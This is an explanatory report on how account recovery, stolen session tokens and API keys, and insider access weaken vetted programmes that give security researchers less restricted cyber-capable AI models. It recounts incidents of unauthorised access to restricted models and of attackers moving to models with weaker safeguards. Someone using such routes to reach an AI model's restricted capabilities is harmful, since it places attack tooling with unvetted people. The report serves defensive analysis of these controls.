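# Account recovery and the security of vetted access to cyber-capable AI models

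## How vetted access works and where account recovery enters

Vetted access means that an AI developer gives a person or organisation a more capable or less restricted model only after checking who they are and how they intend to use it. The two main arrangements in 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, concern computer security. Both admit people whose work is to find and fix weaknesses in software, or to attack systems, with the owner's permission, to show where they are weak.

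Account recovery is how a service restores control of an account to someone who can no longer sign in the normal way, for example because their phone broke or they lost a security key. A vetted user holds the special access through an account, so anyone who gains control of that account through recovery may also gain the access.

### Why developers restrict cyber-capable models

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or to break in. A security team often needs a working exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, to learn whether the flaw is serious, and a criminal wants the same code to carry out an attack. Because their requests to a model can read the same, developers train their public models to refuse some requests and run separate filters that block others. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*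 (2026) that its filters can also block legitimate defensive work. Through vetting, developers learn who is making a request, which they can't tell from the request itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The models had no human help, and the network had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

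Anthropic has restricted access partly to give defenders time. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before comparable models reached everyone else. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. A product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch carries much less risk. The two vetting programmes grant direct access, so their security depends heavily on who is using the model.

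Restricting access cannot keep AI entirely out of attackers' hands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access (the interface through which programs send requests to a model). Vetting does nothing about open models, which anyone can download. The resellers are more relevant here because they show that people already trade in access to models.

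### The two programmes

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which it also calls by the older name Trusted Access for Cyber, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says it has approved about 2,000 organisations. In August 2026 it measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work and available only at the Red level, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. OpenAI ran the test itself and recorded only whether a model would respond, not how well the resulting attack would work. Blue access made little difference on the most dangerous requests, but it helps with ordinary defensive work that the public filters would interrupt.

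The same division applies to the newest models. Both models that solved the AI Security Institute's network keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and relax them only for approved Red organisations. When OpenAI introduced the levels in August, it described both levels as open to approved individuals and organisations. Its current rules let individuals apply only for Blue, although a few may hold Red as an exception. An intruder in a typical individual's account would therefore gain much less access than one in a Red organisation's account.

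In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three levels cover the Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet model families, but they differ in which requests the safeguards allow. Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden to everyone.

| Level | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
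|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals aged 18 or over; organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as malware analysis, code review and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; fewer refusals on the Astra models; authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals; organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming reported flaws |
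| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher levels of access. An individual applying for Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their security work. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access must also provide evidence that outsiders can check, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

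### From application to daily use

A researcher who works alone, looking for flaws in open-source software and reporting them to its maintainers, can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. Both require identity proofing, which establishes that an applicant is a particular real person or organisation, usually once, at enrolment. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with her phone. Photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards are not accepted. The document links a name to a face, and the selfie checks that the face belongs to the person holding the phone. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps both, and Anthropic can consult the records later, for instance to review an appeal. Applicants for an organisation also supply its legal name, address and registration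 number.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has lengthened Red Team reviews. OpenAI warns applicants that completing every step does not guarantee approval.

Approval then attaches to an account. OpenAI has the researcher sign in to the account she wants to use and complete the whole application from there. Anthropic approves one "organisation", its term for the unit that holds a customer's users and settings. The approval does not carry over to the customer's other organisations, and a Claude account and an account on the Claude Console, the site for developers, count as separate organisations. After the passport check, the model answers requests that come from an approved account, whoever is typing them.

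Each time the researcher returns, the service authenticates her by checking that she controls the credentials tied to the account. A password is the simplest credential. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two or more kinds of evidence, such as a password and a device. An attacker with a fake sign-in page can still collect a password and a texted code and immediately use both on the real site, so both companies have moved towards credentials that resist phishing.

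The usual one is the passkey, a cryptographic credential that works only with the genuine site. When the researcher creates a passkey, her device generates a pair of matched keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the service. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random value, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. The device never sends the private key to the service, and the browser will use the passkey only at the web address where she created it, so a look-alike site receives nothing it can reuse.

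Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account or password manager, which is convenient but leaves the secret in more than one place. A hardware security key is a small physical device that stores a passkey so that it cannot be copied to another device. Individual Daybreak users must register at least one hardware key, plus a second sign-in method, under a setting called Advanced Account Security. OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information the key supplies at registration, and a passkey saved on a phone or laptop does not meet the rule. OpenAI gave individuals who already had access until 1 October 2026 to comply.

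Anthropic's requirements depend on the access level. Organisations with Defense Access must attest that they use MFA, and from 15 December 2026 the MFA must be phishing-resistant, as the two higher levels already require. Red Team Access adds conditions such as company-controlled devices and background checks. Anthropic relies partly on the customer's word for the strength of the sign-in, although the Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements that Anthropic can see.

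After a successful sign-in, the service gives the researcher's browser or app a session token, a temporary credential that keeps her signed in. She can switch on Daybreak in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and work for some time without touching her hardware key. Until the token expires, a thief who copied it would need neither her hardware key nor her passport. OpenAI shortens sessions for users of *Advanced Account Security* and lets them see and end open sessions. Programs that call a model usually use an API key instead, a string of characters that does a similar job and can last much longer. For Defense Access in the Console, Anthropic currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and it requires customers at the higher levels to turn API keys off.

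An employee of a security firm gets access through the firm instead. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the firm submits a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI decides which level the firm may have. An owner of the firm's workspace then turns on access for chosen staff. Anthropic also lets an administrator add people without a new application, up to the level's limit, though at the two higher levels they must belong to the team named in the application. On Anthropic's Team plans, access covers every user. In these cases the developer has checked the firm and the person who applied for it, but relies largely on the firm to know its own staff.

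Firms with Daybreak Red must also enforce single sign-on (SSO), in which staff sign in to outside services through one employer-managed account. OpenAI says SSO controls only how people sign in, while membership and administrator roles remain separate. SSO lets a firm apply one strict sign-in rule everywhere. An employee who loses a phone usually goes to the employer to regain access, and the developer sees only that the employer's system has authenticated someone.

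### Where recovery enters

A provider vets a person but gives model access to an account, and identity proofing links the two only once. After that, the service checks a credential and assumes the person who enrolled it still has it. That assumption is fairly safe for a hardware key, since nobody can copy the key and its owner will probably notice if it goes missing. It fails when a researcher loses the key or replaces the phone that held her only passkey. The account still exists and is still approved, but nobody can sign in to it.

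Account recovery reconnects a person with their account. The service must decide whether a claimant is the researcher without the credentials that would normally prove it, and the other evidence it uses is often weaker than what it required the first time. She showed a government document and her face to obtain vetted access, but a claimant only needs to be able to read her mailbox to recover an ordinary account by email. A service that accepts the weaker evidence may give her vetted access to someone else, even if the original check had no fault. One remedy is re-proofing, which repeats the identity check before the service restores control or privileges, though it takes time and can also fail.

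Some protection remains if the wrong person gets in. Besides identity verification and account security, OpenAI relies on monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations, and Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse. A legal attestation binds the person who made it and will not trouble an impostor much. Monitoring is more useful, since it may catch conduct outside the approved work. But the account exists for work that resembles an attack, so the early stages of a real one may not stand out as they would on an ordinary account. That is a reason to take care over who gets back in, and services generally decide the matter through one or more of these channels:

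- Email: the service sends a link or code to the address on file, and whoever can read that mailbox can use it. OpenAI turns this channel off under Advanced Account Security, along with recovery by text message, because an attacker may already control the mailbox or the phone number.
- Saved codes: the user stores single-use secrets in advance, which OpenAI calls recovery keys, and whoever holds one can start a recovery.
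- Phone number: the service sends a code by text message or call, which reaches the wrong person after a SIM swap, the transfer of a number to a SIM card held by someone other than its rightful user.
- Support desk: staff or software, at the service or at an employer, can reset a user's credentials after judging whether the claimant is genuine.
- Employer's administrator: someone at the firm restores an employee's sign-in through the system that the firm manages. If SSO fails and locks everyone out, OpenAI directs firms to its own support staff, and it advises them to have a second workspace owner or another approved recovery method in place beforehand.

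## Why the easiest way in sets the security of an account

An intruder needs only one way into a vetted account. A hardware key may make the sign-in very hard to defeat, but an intruder can also get in with a live session token or through a successful account recovery. By this weakest-link argument, the account is about as secure as its easiest route.

### The arithmetic of alternative routes

Suppose an account has n routes, and that over a year an intruder gets through route number i with probability pᵢ. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more or less likely to fail. The chance that all of them hold is then the product of the chances that each one holds. The account falls if at least one route fails, so the chance of compromise is:

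P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attacker could get into a researcher's account by three routes, with invented risks of 0.1% a year for the sign-in, 1% for a stolen session and 2% for recovery. The chance that all three hold for a year is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.969, so the chance of compromise is about 3.1%. The table shows how much improving each route on its own would lower that risk.

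| Change (all figures invented) | Chance of compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Sign-in risk removed entirely | 3.0% |
| Stolen-session risk halved, to 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Recovery risk halved, to 1% | 2.1% |

A perfect sign-in would lower her total risk, P, by only a tenth of a percentage point, because that is all the risk the sign-in carries. Halving the risk from recovery would lower P by a full point. When the separate risks are small, P is close to their sum, so taking a tenth of a point off any route lowers P by about the same amount.

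That holds only for an account that already has a strong sign-in. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews the known attacks on passkeys and concludes that successful ones take substantial effort and resources. An account with only a password would have a much larger first term, and a passkey might be the best improvement its owner could make.

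### Mapping the routes

Many routes into an account run through other accounts, so the sign-in methods listed on its settings page don't show all of them. In 2019 researchers introduced account access graphs to map these routes. Each point in the graph stands for an account, a device or a credential, and an arrow from one point to another means that having the first helps someone get access to the second.

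*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a graph G = (V, E, C) as a set of vertices V, a set of colours C and a set of coloured arrows E ⊆ V × V × C. Arrows of the same colour into a vertex represent things an intruder needs together, while arrows of different colours represent alternatives. In a graph of a vetted researcher's account, the hardware key and the PIN that unlocks it would share a colour, and a saved recovery key would have its own.

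The paper's example is an email account that its owner can open with a password or recover by text message. Her phone shows the full text of incoming messages on its lock screen. Anyone who steals the phone can therefore recover the account without unlocking the phone or knowing the password, however strong it is.

Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor and define it relative to a particular attacker. An account has a backdoor for an attacker who can compromise it with the help of at least one recovery method, but not through the primary sign-in methods alone. They consider four attackers: one who can get hold of text messages (for example through a SIM swap), one who has learned passwords, one who can guess weak secrets such as the answers to security questions, and one who steals devices. An account can have a backdoor for the SIM swapper and none for the device thief, so a claim that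 its recovery is secure is incomplete without specifying the attacker.

With single sign-on, a backdoor into an employee's work account is also a backdoor into every service the employee signs in to through it. The way a Daybreak Red firm's IT department restores access for a locked-out employee is therefore one of the routes to OpenAI's least restricted cyber models.

The same researchers interviewed 20 people in early 2020 and drew a graph for each. The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices, although the interviewers did not try to list every account. In 14 of the 20, the vertex that offered the most ways into others was a device, usually a phone. Seven people had cycles, in which each account or device helped to open the next and the last opened the first. Three of these cases came from a pair of email accounts that served as each other's recovery address, so whoever took one could take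 both. The participants were young and were partly recruited on university campuses, so the counts may not apply to security professionals. Few had understood how interconnected their setups were, which is probably true of a wider group.

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, turned such graphs into scores. They rated passwords and PINs low, codes from apps or text messages medium, and hardware such as security keys high. A route that needs several credentials gets the highest of their scores, because an intruder must defeat the hardest one. If any one of several routes is enough to get in, the account gets the lowest of the routes' scores.

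Büttner and Gruschka applied this scoring method to 94 Google users and 91 Apple users surveyed in January 2023. About two-thirds of the Google users had turned on multi-factor authentication, yet no Google account scored high and most scored low, mainly because their owners had listed a recovery email address. This result is partly due to an assumption. The researchers could not inspect the mailboxes, so they rated every one low, though a mailbox protected by a hardware key would deserve a higher score. They also left out the extra checks that Google makes when a sign-in looks unusual. The rule for combining scores doesn't depend on either choice, though. Someone who buys a security key but leaves email recovery on has an account about as safe as the mailbox.

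The survey also showed why people keep those routes. Ten of the Google accounts and 17 of the Apple accounts depended on a single thing that the owner could lose, which was their main phone in all but one case. A second way back in would protect those people from a lockout, but would also add another term to the product in the formula above.

### Where the formula is too simple

In practice, the routes into an account are rarely independent, because they share parts. One phone may hold a passkey, receive recovery codes and keep a session open. Personal details create less visible links. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021), a study of how online accounts depend on one another, treats the personal information in a compromised account, such as a phone number or a citizen ID, as potential credentials for other accounts. Several accounts that each look harmless can together supply everything needed to get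 into another.

Hardening one part of an account's security can also move the risk to another part that many accounts share. For example, *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) finds that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the company that syncs them. The user's account with that company has its own recovery process, which then affects the security of every account whose passkey is stored there.

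The effect of dependence between failures varies with whether an intruder needs one thing or several. When any one route is enough, the effect is modest. In the example, the chance of compromise would be 2%, the largest single risk, if the three routes always failed together, and 3.1%, the sum of the risks, if no two ever failed together. Any other pattern of dependence gives a total within that range.

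Dependence matters far more for credentials that an intruder needs together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a password has a 5% chance of leaking each year and a second factor has a 2% chance of failing. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.1%, the figure for sign-in above. If the owner keeps both on one phone, a single theft may yield both, and the risk could rise as high as 2%, so multi-factor authentication on one device can be much weaker than its name suggests.

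The formula also describes a fixed set of routes, but an intruder who gets in can change the set. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the graphs with steps in which a user or an adversary adds or removes credentials. If a thief steals a session that would expire in hours, they can keep access for longer if they can register their own credential. Many services limit the damage by requiring a fresh sign-in before anyone changes the security settings, so Hammann and colleagues draw an open email session as a separate vertex with fewer powers than the full account.

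A more serious complication is that the formula treats each p as fixed, while attackers who fail on one route try another. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives two examples from companies that it accuses of secretly harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff judged their protections weaker. Neither case involved account recovery, but both show determined users moving to the easiest option left.

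When attackers switch to another way in, a defender gains less from any single improvement. If the researcher could eliminate stolen sessions, then by the formula her risk would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%. If some of the thieves then turned to recovery and raised its risk from 2% to 2.5%, her total risk would be 2.6%, and she would get only half the expected reduction.

### How intruders have reached AI models so far

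Recovery is the largest risk in the example only because its invented figure is the largest. Most public incidents involving AI models point to other risks.

The best-known case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a summary of the reporting published two days later, one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used the contractor's access and leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where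 the model was. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these reports, nobody recovered a lost account or impersonated a vetted user. One member of the group already had some legitimate access as a contractor, a route that a map of any Glasswing customer's accounts would not have included.

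David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and thousands of their staff probably had access. The formula is consistent with his view if each person counts as a route. If a firm had the full 75 users that Red Team Access allows, and each had the invented 3.1% annual risk, the chance of at least one account being taken over within a year would be about 90%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 7%. These people are not independent either, since one administrator may be able to reset all of their accounts.

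The other large body of evidence concerns stolen session tokens and API keys. On 2 August 2026, someone released data from 5,871 computers for free on the messaging service Telegram. The computers were infected with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, tokens and keys. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, searched the data for credentials to AI services. It found 561 different session tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired when the data came out. It also found 2,937 encrypted sign-in tokens, most issued by OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two smaller services.

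A thief who replays a working token doesn't have to go through sign-in or account recovery. Okta's counts are an upper limit on what a thief could have used, because an unexpired token may still fail, for instance if the company has ended the session or accepts connections only from known addresses. The counts also don't separate vetted accounts from others. In the same data, 94% of Google tokens were unexpired, compared with 29% of Anthropic's, which suggests that shorter sessions reduce the number of usable tokens.

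Stolen access to AI services has an established market. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who offer these services at 70% to 90% below the normal price. Some use stolen accounts, and others run up free trial credits through fake sign-ups. The owners of stolen accounts receive the bills: one software architect found a charge of $25,000 in April, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 10 September that thieves were using infostealers to take over signed-in Claude sessions and use up the paid allowance without learning a password. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported an October warning from the security firm Symantec about Aoki, an infostealer that takes keys and tokens from AI coding assistants, including Claude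 and Gemini. Vetted researchers do much of their work in tools of that type.

Some buyers of stolen access want it for more than cheap text. Anthropic traced a month-long campaign against European political parties and media to one French-speaking hacktivist, who ran it entirely on stolen API keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used a key from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief can resell a stolen key, or use it to charge computing to its owner and make the activity look like the owner's. This disguise would be most useful on a vetted account, where such activity stands out least.

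Anthropic reported that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group compromised an AI vendor's model-testing system, stole the vendor's production API keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic said that the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that the attackers never compromised Anthropic's own systems. It found no malicious use of its Mythos models in the cyber operations it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026.

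None of these cases involved someone taking over a vetted AI account through its recovery process. This only somewhat weakens any claim that recovery is the weakest link today. Data from infected computers includes stolen tokens because infostealers collect them, but it would not reveal a fraudulent call to a support desk. The vetting programmes' current levels are also only months old. In the service's records, a successful fraudulent recovery looks like a legitimate user regaining access after losing a phone.

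### When recovery matters more

Defenders of the recovery-first view can reply that the other ways into an account are getting harder to use. Passkeys have already made password theft much less useful, although Okta observes that they do not prevent the use of a stolen session or key. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now limit how long some vetted users' sessions or keys last. A newer technique, Device-Bound Session Credentials, ties a session cryptographically to the computer where it began, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. Chrome on Windows has supported it since March 2026, but each website has to add support as well, so it has probably had little effect on theft so far.

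Suppose that such measures cut the risk of a stolen session in the example from 1% to 0.1%. The researcher's total risk falls from 3.1% to 2.2%, and recovery's share of it rises from about two-thirds to about nine-tenths. Halving the recovery risk would still remove about one percentage point, but that would now cut her total risk almost in half, to 1.2%. Recovery would become more dangerous in absolute terms only if thieves who could no longer use stolen sessions switched to it, as Alibaba and Zhipu switched methods when Anthropic blocked the ones they preferred.

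How many attackers would move to account recovery depends on what they want. A reseller of cheap access can use whichever accounts an infostealer yields, and will probably look for easier victims before spending an afternoon impersonating one person. Someone who needs Red-level access has far fewer accounts to choose from and a stronger reason to persist. Recovery appeals to that attacker because, unlike token theft, it can begin through some channels without touching the victim's computer. Hardening sessions and keys is therefore likely to push the most worrying attackers towards recovery sooner than the ordinary ones. It would do nothing about a contractor who already has access, which was the route in the Mythos Preview case.

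Session theft can also lead to account recovery, because a victim may have to reset her credentials and sign in again. Anthropic described a criminal operation whose malware stayed on the victim's computer and collected each new session after the old one had been shut down. In such a case, even a recovery granted to the right person would give the thief access again until the victim cleaned or replaced the computer.

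Stronger credentials also add to recovery work, because an owner who loses her only hardware key has no synced copy and has to ask the service to let her back in. The vetted users with the strongest sign-in may therefore need recovery most, and an impostor's request would arrive among theirs.

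## Recovery by email, saved codes and secret questions

A vetted researcher who loses her only hardware key has to give the service other evidence of who she is. Websites have long accepted control of a mailbox, a code saved in advance, or the answer to a personal question.

### What each method takes as proof

Email recovery treats access to the inbox as proof of identity, since whoever uses the emailed link or code before it expires gets control of the account. Users like the method because they already have an email address and don't need to prepare anything. It assumes that only the owner can read the mailbox, though the service can't see how well the mail provider protects it. It also assumes that the address is right. *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), an audit of recovery at popular websites, found services that accepted unconfirmed recovery addresses. If a user mistypes her address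 at sign-up, her recovery messages could go to a stranger.

A service usually generates one or more random codes for a user to save when she turns on MFA, and anyone who later enters an unused code gets past the missing factor. Nobody can guess a code from facts about the user, and the method doesn't depend on a mail provider or phone company. But she may have to keep the code for years and still find it when she needs it. A copy works as well as the original, and she can be tricked into typing a code into a fake site, which can't happen with a passkey.

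Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), liken saved recovery codes to a strong password that the website generates. They warn that storing the codes in the same password manager as one's passwords puts both factors in one place. Codes matter most at services that encrypt data so that the company can't read it, like the one Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues examined in *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (2024). At such services, support staff may be unable to restore the data even for a user they recognise.

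To set up a secret question, the user records an answer, such as the name of her first school. She proves her identity later by repeating it. This works only if she remembers the answer and nobody else knows or can guess it.

### How secret questions failed

In 2008 someone got into the webmail account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by using public information to work out the answer to her security question. *When the Password Doesn't Work* (Reeder and Schechter, 2011), a review of backup sign-in methods, describes that case and one from 2009, in which a hacker published confidential Twitter data from executives' accounts. He got into the accounts by guessing answers to security questions and having a password-reset email sent to an address he owned.

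The four most popular webmail providers of the time, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, all used personal questions to reset passwords. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, asked people to answer the providers' questions and then asked their acquaintances to guess the answers. Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2009) quotes the results. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail passwords guessed 17% of the answers. Guessing the most popular answers of other participants matched 13% of answers within five attempts, partly because the participants lived in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

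Many questions ask for a name, and some names are very common. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2010) found that, apart from full names, no kind of name offered more than 8 bits of security against someone with three guesses. Eight bits correspond to a 1 in 256 chance per guess, so three guesses would open at least one account in about 84. A criminal who tried a million accounts could therefore open thousands, though the chance of getting into one chosen person's account would be small.

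Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, used far more data, drawn from Google's records of hundreds of millions of answers. They found that secret questions were much weaker than the passwords users choose. One major cause was that users often gave false answers, which offer little protection if many people invent the same one. In their survey, 37% of participants had lied. They also found that 40% of users could not remember their answers when they needed them to recover an account. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) confirmed earlier findings using 3.9 million answers leaked from a dating site.

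Websites have since largely abandoned secret questions. Of the 48 password-based sites that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, only one still used them for password resets, and it also required access to the user's email.

### Losing the second factor on live websites

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, studied what happens when users lose their second factor. They first read the public help pages of 1,303 websites that offer MFA and recorded which recovery methods the pages described. At least half of the sites described one method or none.

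| Recovery method in the help pages | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the site's support | 491 | 37.68% |
| Backup codes | 451 | 34.61% |
| Contact a local administrator, such as a university's IT staff | 159 | 12.20% |
| Another MFA method | 150 | 11.51% |
| Backup email address | 49 | 3.76% |
| Photograph or official identity document | 30 | 2.30% |
| Secret questions | 16 | 1.23% |
| No recovery method documented | 321 | 24.64% |

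Although 179 of the sites accepted hardware tokens at sign-in, none offered them for recovery. Most of the 179 required users to set up another MFA method as well, a requirement that Amft and colleagues did not find for other methods. They suspect that sites see the tokens as hard to use and easy to lose. Some help pages advised users to buy several tokens, which provides a spare but costs more.

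In August and September 2022, the team opened free accounts on 71 sites: 28 high-ranking ones, 27 random ones and 16 chosen for unusual features. On each site they turned on the first MFA method offered. A week later, they asked to regain access, posing as users who still had their password and mailbox but had lost the second factor and any backup codes. They regained 37 accounts (52.11%), lost access to 30 (42.25%) and received no answer about the other four.

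Access to the mailbox was enough at 26 of the 37 sites, or about 37% of all 71 tested. This probably overstates how often email overrode MFA, because the 26 appear to include six sites where email was the second factor from the start. If so, email replaced a different second factor at 20 of the other 65 sites, or 31%.

The researchers recovered ten more accounts by supplying details such as the date they had created the account, their address or their internet provider. Amft and colleagues consider this no safer than secret questions, since an intruder could often guess such facts or find them in public sources or in the mailbox. Four sites restored access immediately and asked for nothing. Three made the researchers wait 3 to 14 days and sent warnings to the mailbox during that time.

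Backup codes did little to protect an account if the site also accepted another recovery method. Thirty-nine of the sites issued backup codes, and the researchers got back into 22 of their accounts on those sites without using one. Only six of the 39 tried to check during set-up that the user had saved the codes.

The researchers name no sites, but they sort the refusals by reason. Ten sites, as a matter of policy, accepted only the original second factor or the recovery method set up in advance. Thirteen, including sites dealing in cryptocurrency, payments, domain names and web hosting, demanded identity documents or financial records, which the researchers declined to send. The researchers could not reach another six, for instance because the site gave no support to free accounts. Similar businesses elsewhere in the sample restored accounts to someone who controlled little more than the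 mailbox, so a site's line of work did not reliably predict how strict it was. The sites' warnings were also unreliable. Nine sites gave an account back after stating explicitly that they would not, and six accounts were lost without any warning.

Two business-oriented sites required an account owner to approve the reset. The researchers' accounts had only one user, so the approval request went back to the person who had asked for the reset. Owner approval adds security only if someone other than the requester gives it, which matters for small firms whose workspace has a single owner.

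These results come from new and almost empty accounts. Some support teams reasoned that restoring access to an unused account did no harm, and others that losing one did no harm, so a service might treat a valuable account more strictly. But the researchers regained half of the accounts at sites that are useless without payment details, which suggests that sensitive data did not make sites much more careful. The study provides almost no direct evidence about hardware keys, because only one of the 71 accounts used one as its main second factor.

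Amft and colleagues recommend that services collect the evidence they will require for recovery during set-up, and tell users then what happens if they lose it. They suggest backup codes, a separate channel such as bank statements, or a second device with an authenticator app. They also suggest regularly prompting users to check that their recovery method still works. Services should also follow their published rules, because a lenient exception gives intruders a way in that the account's owner doesn't know about.

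They generally advise against identity documents, since most websites know too little about a user to match a document to an account. Where documents are necessary, they say a service should collect them early. Providers of vetted access already do this for individuals, so they can compare a new document with the earlier one.

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 78 popular services in *Adventures in Recovery Land*. They too gave up the second factor and backup codes but kept the mailbox, and they regained access to 52.6% of their accounts. Two separate teams therefore got back into about half of their accounts, though both favoured popular sites and their samples may overlap.

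Gerlitz and colleagues also found that 28 of the services never mentioned during set-up that a user might lose the second factor, and that only about a fifth forced users to save a backup. At 14 services, users who could not sign in saw neither a suggestion to use a backup nor a link to support.

### What a mailbox opens without the password

In both tests the users still had their password. Someone who controls only the mailbox has to reset the password first, so the risk depends on how a site's reset rules combine with its sign-in rules. Wang and colleagues examined these rules at 50 major websites between August and October 2024 and wrote them as logical formulas. X stands for access to the account, P for the password, E for the mailbox and A for an authenticator app. The arrow ⇐ means "is implied by", and ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or".

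Consider a site that asks for a password and an emailed code at sign-in, and resets a forgotten password by email:

X ⇐ P ∧ E

P ⇐ E

Anyone who has the mailbox can get the password, so E can replace P in the first line. That gives X ⇐ E ∧ E, or simply X ⇐ E. The user completes two steps every time she signs in, but an intruder needs only her mailbox. If the second factor is an authenticator app instead, the substitution gives X ⇐ E ∧ A, so an intruder still needs two things, the mailbox and the app.

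Of the 50 sites, 33 offered two-factor sign-in. With it turned on, 18 of them (54.5%) still reset the password by email alone, and at six (18.2%) access to the mailbox was enough to get into the account. At 12 sites (36.4%), someone could get in with only one factor other than a passkey, such as the mailbox, text messages or an authenticator app. Wang and colleagues call the second factor at these sites an illusion. At the other sites that offered it, the second factor made a large difference. Without it, access to the mailbox alone was enough to get into accounts at 44 of the 49 sites that allowed single-factor sign-in.

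| Study | Sites | What the tester still had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amft and colleagues | 71 | Password and mailbox; contacted support if necessary | Regained 52.1%; the mailbox sufficed at 36.6% |
| Gerlitz and colleagues | 78 | Password and mailbox | Regained 52.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 33 | Mailbox only; did not contact support | Could enter 18.2%; could reset the password at 54.5% |

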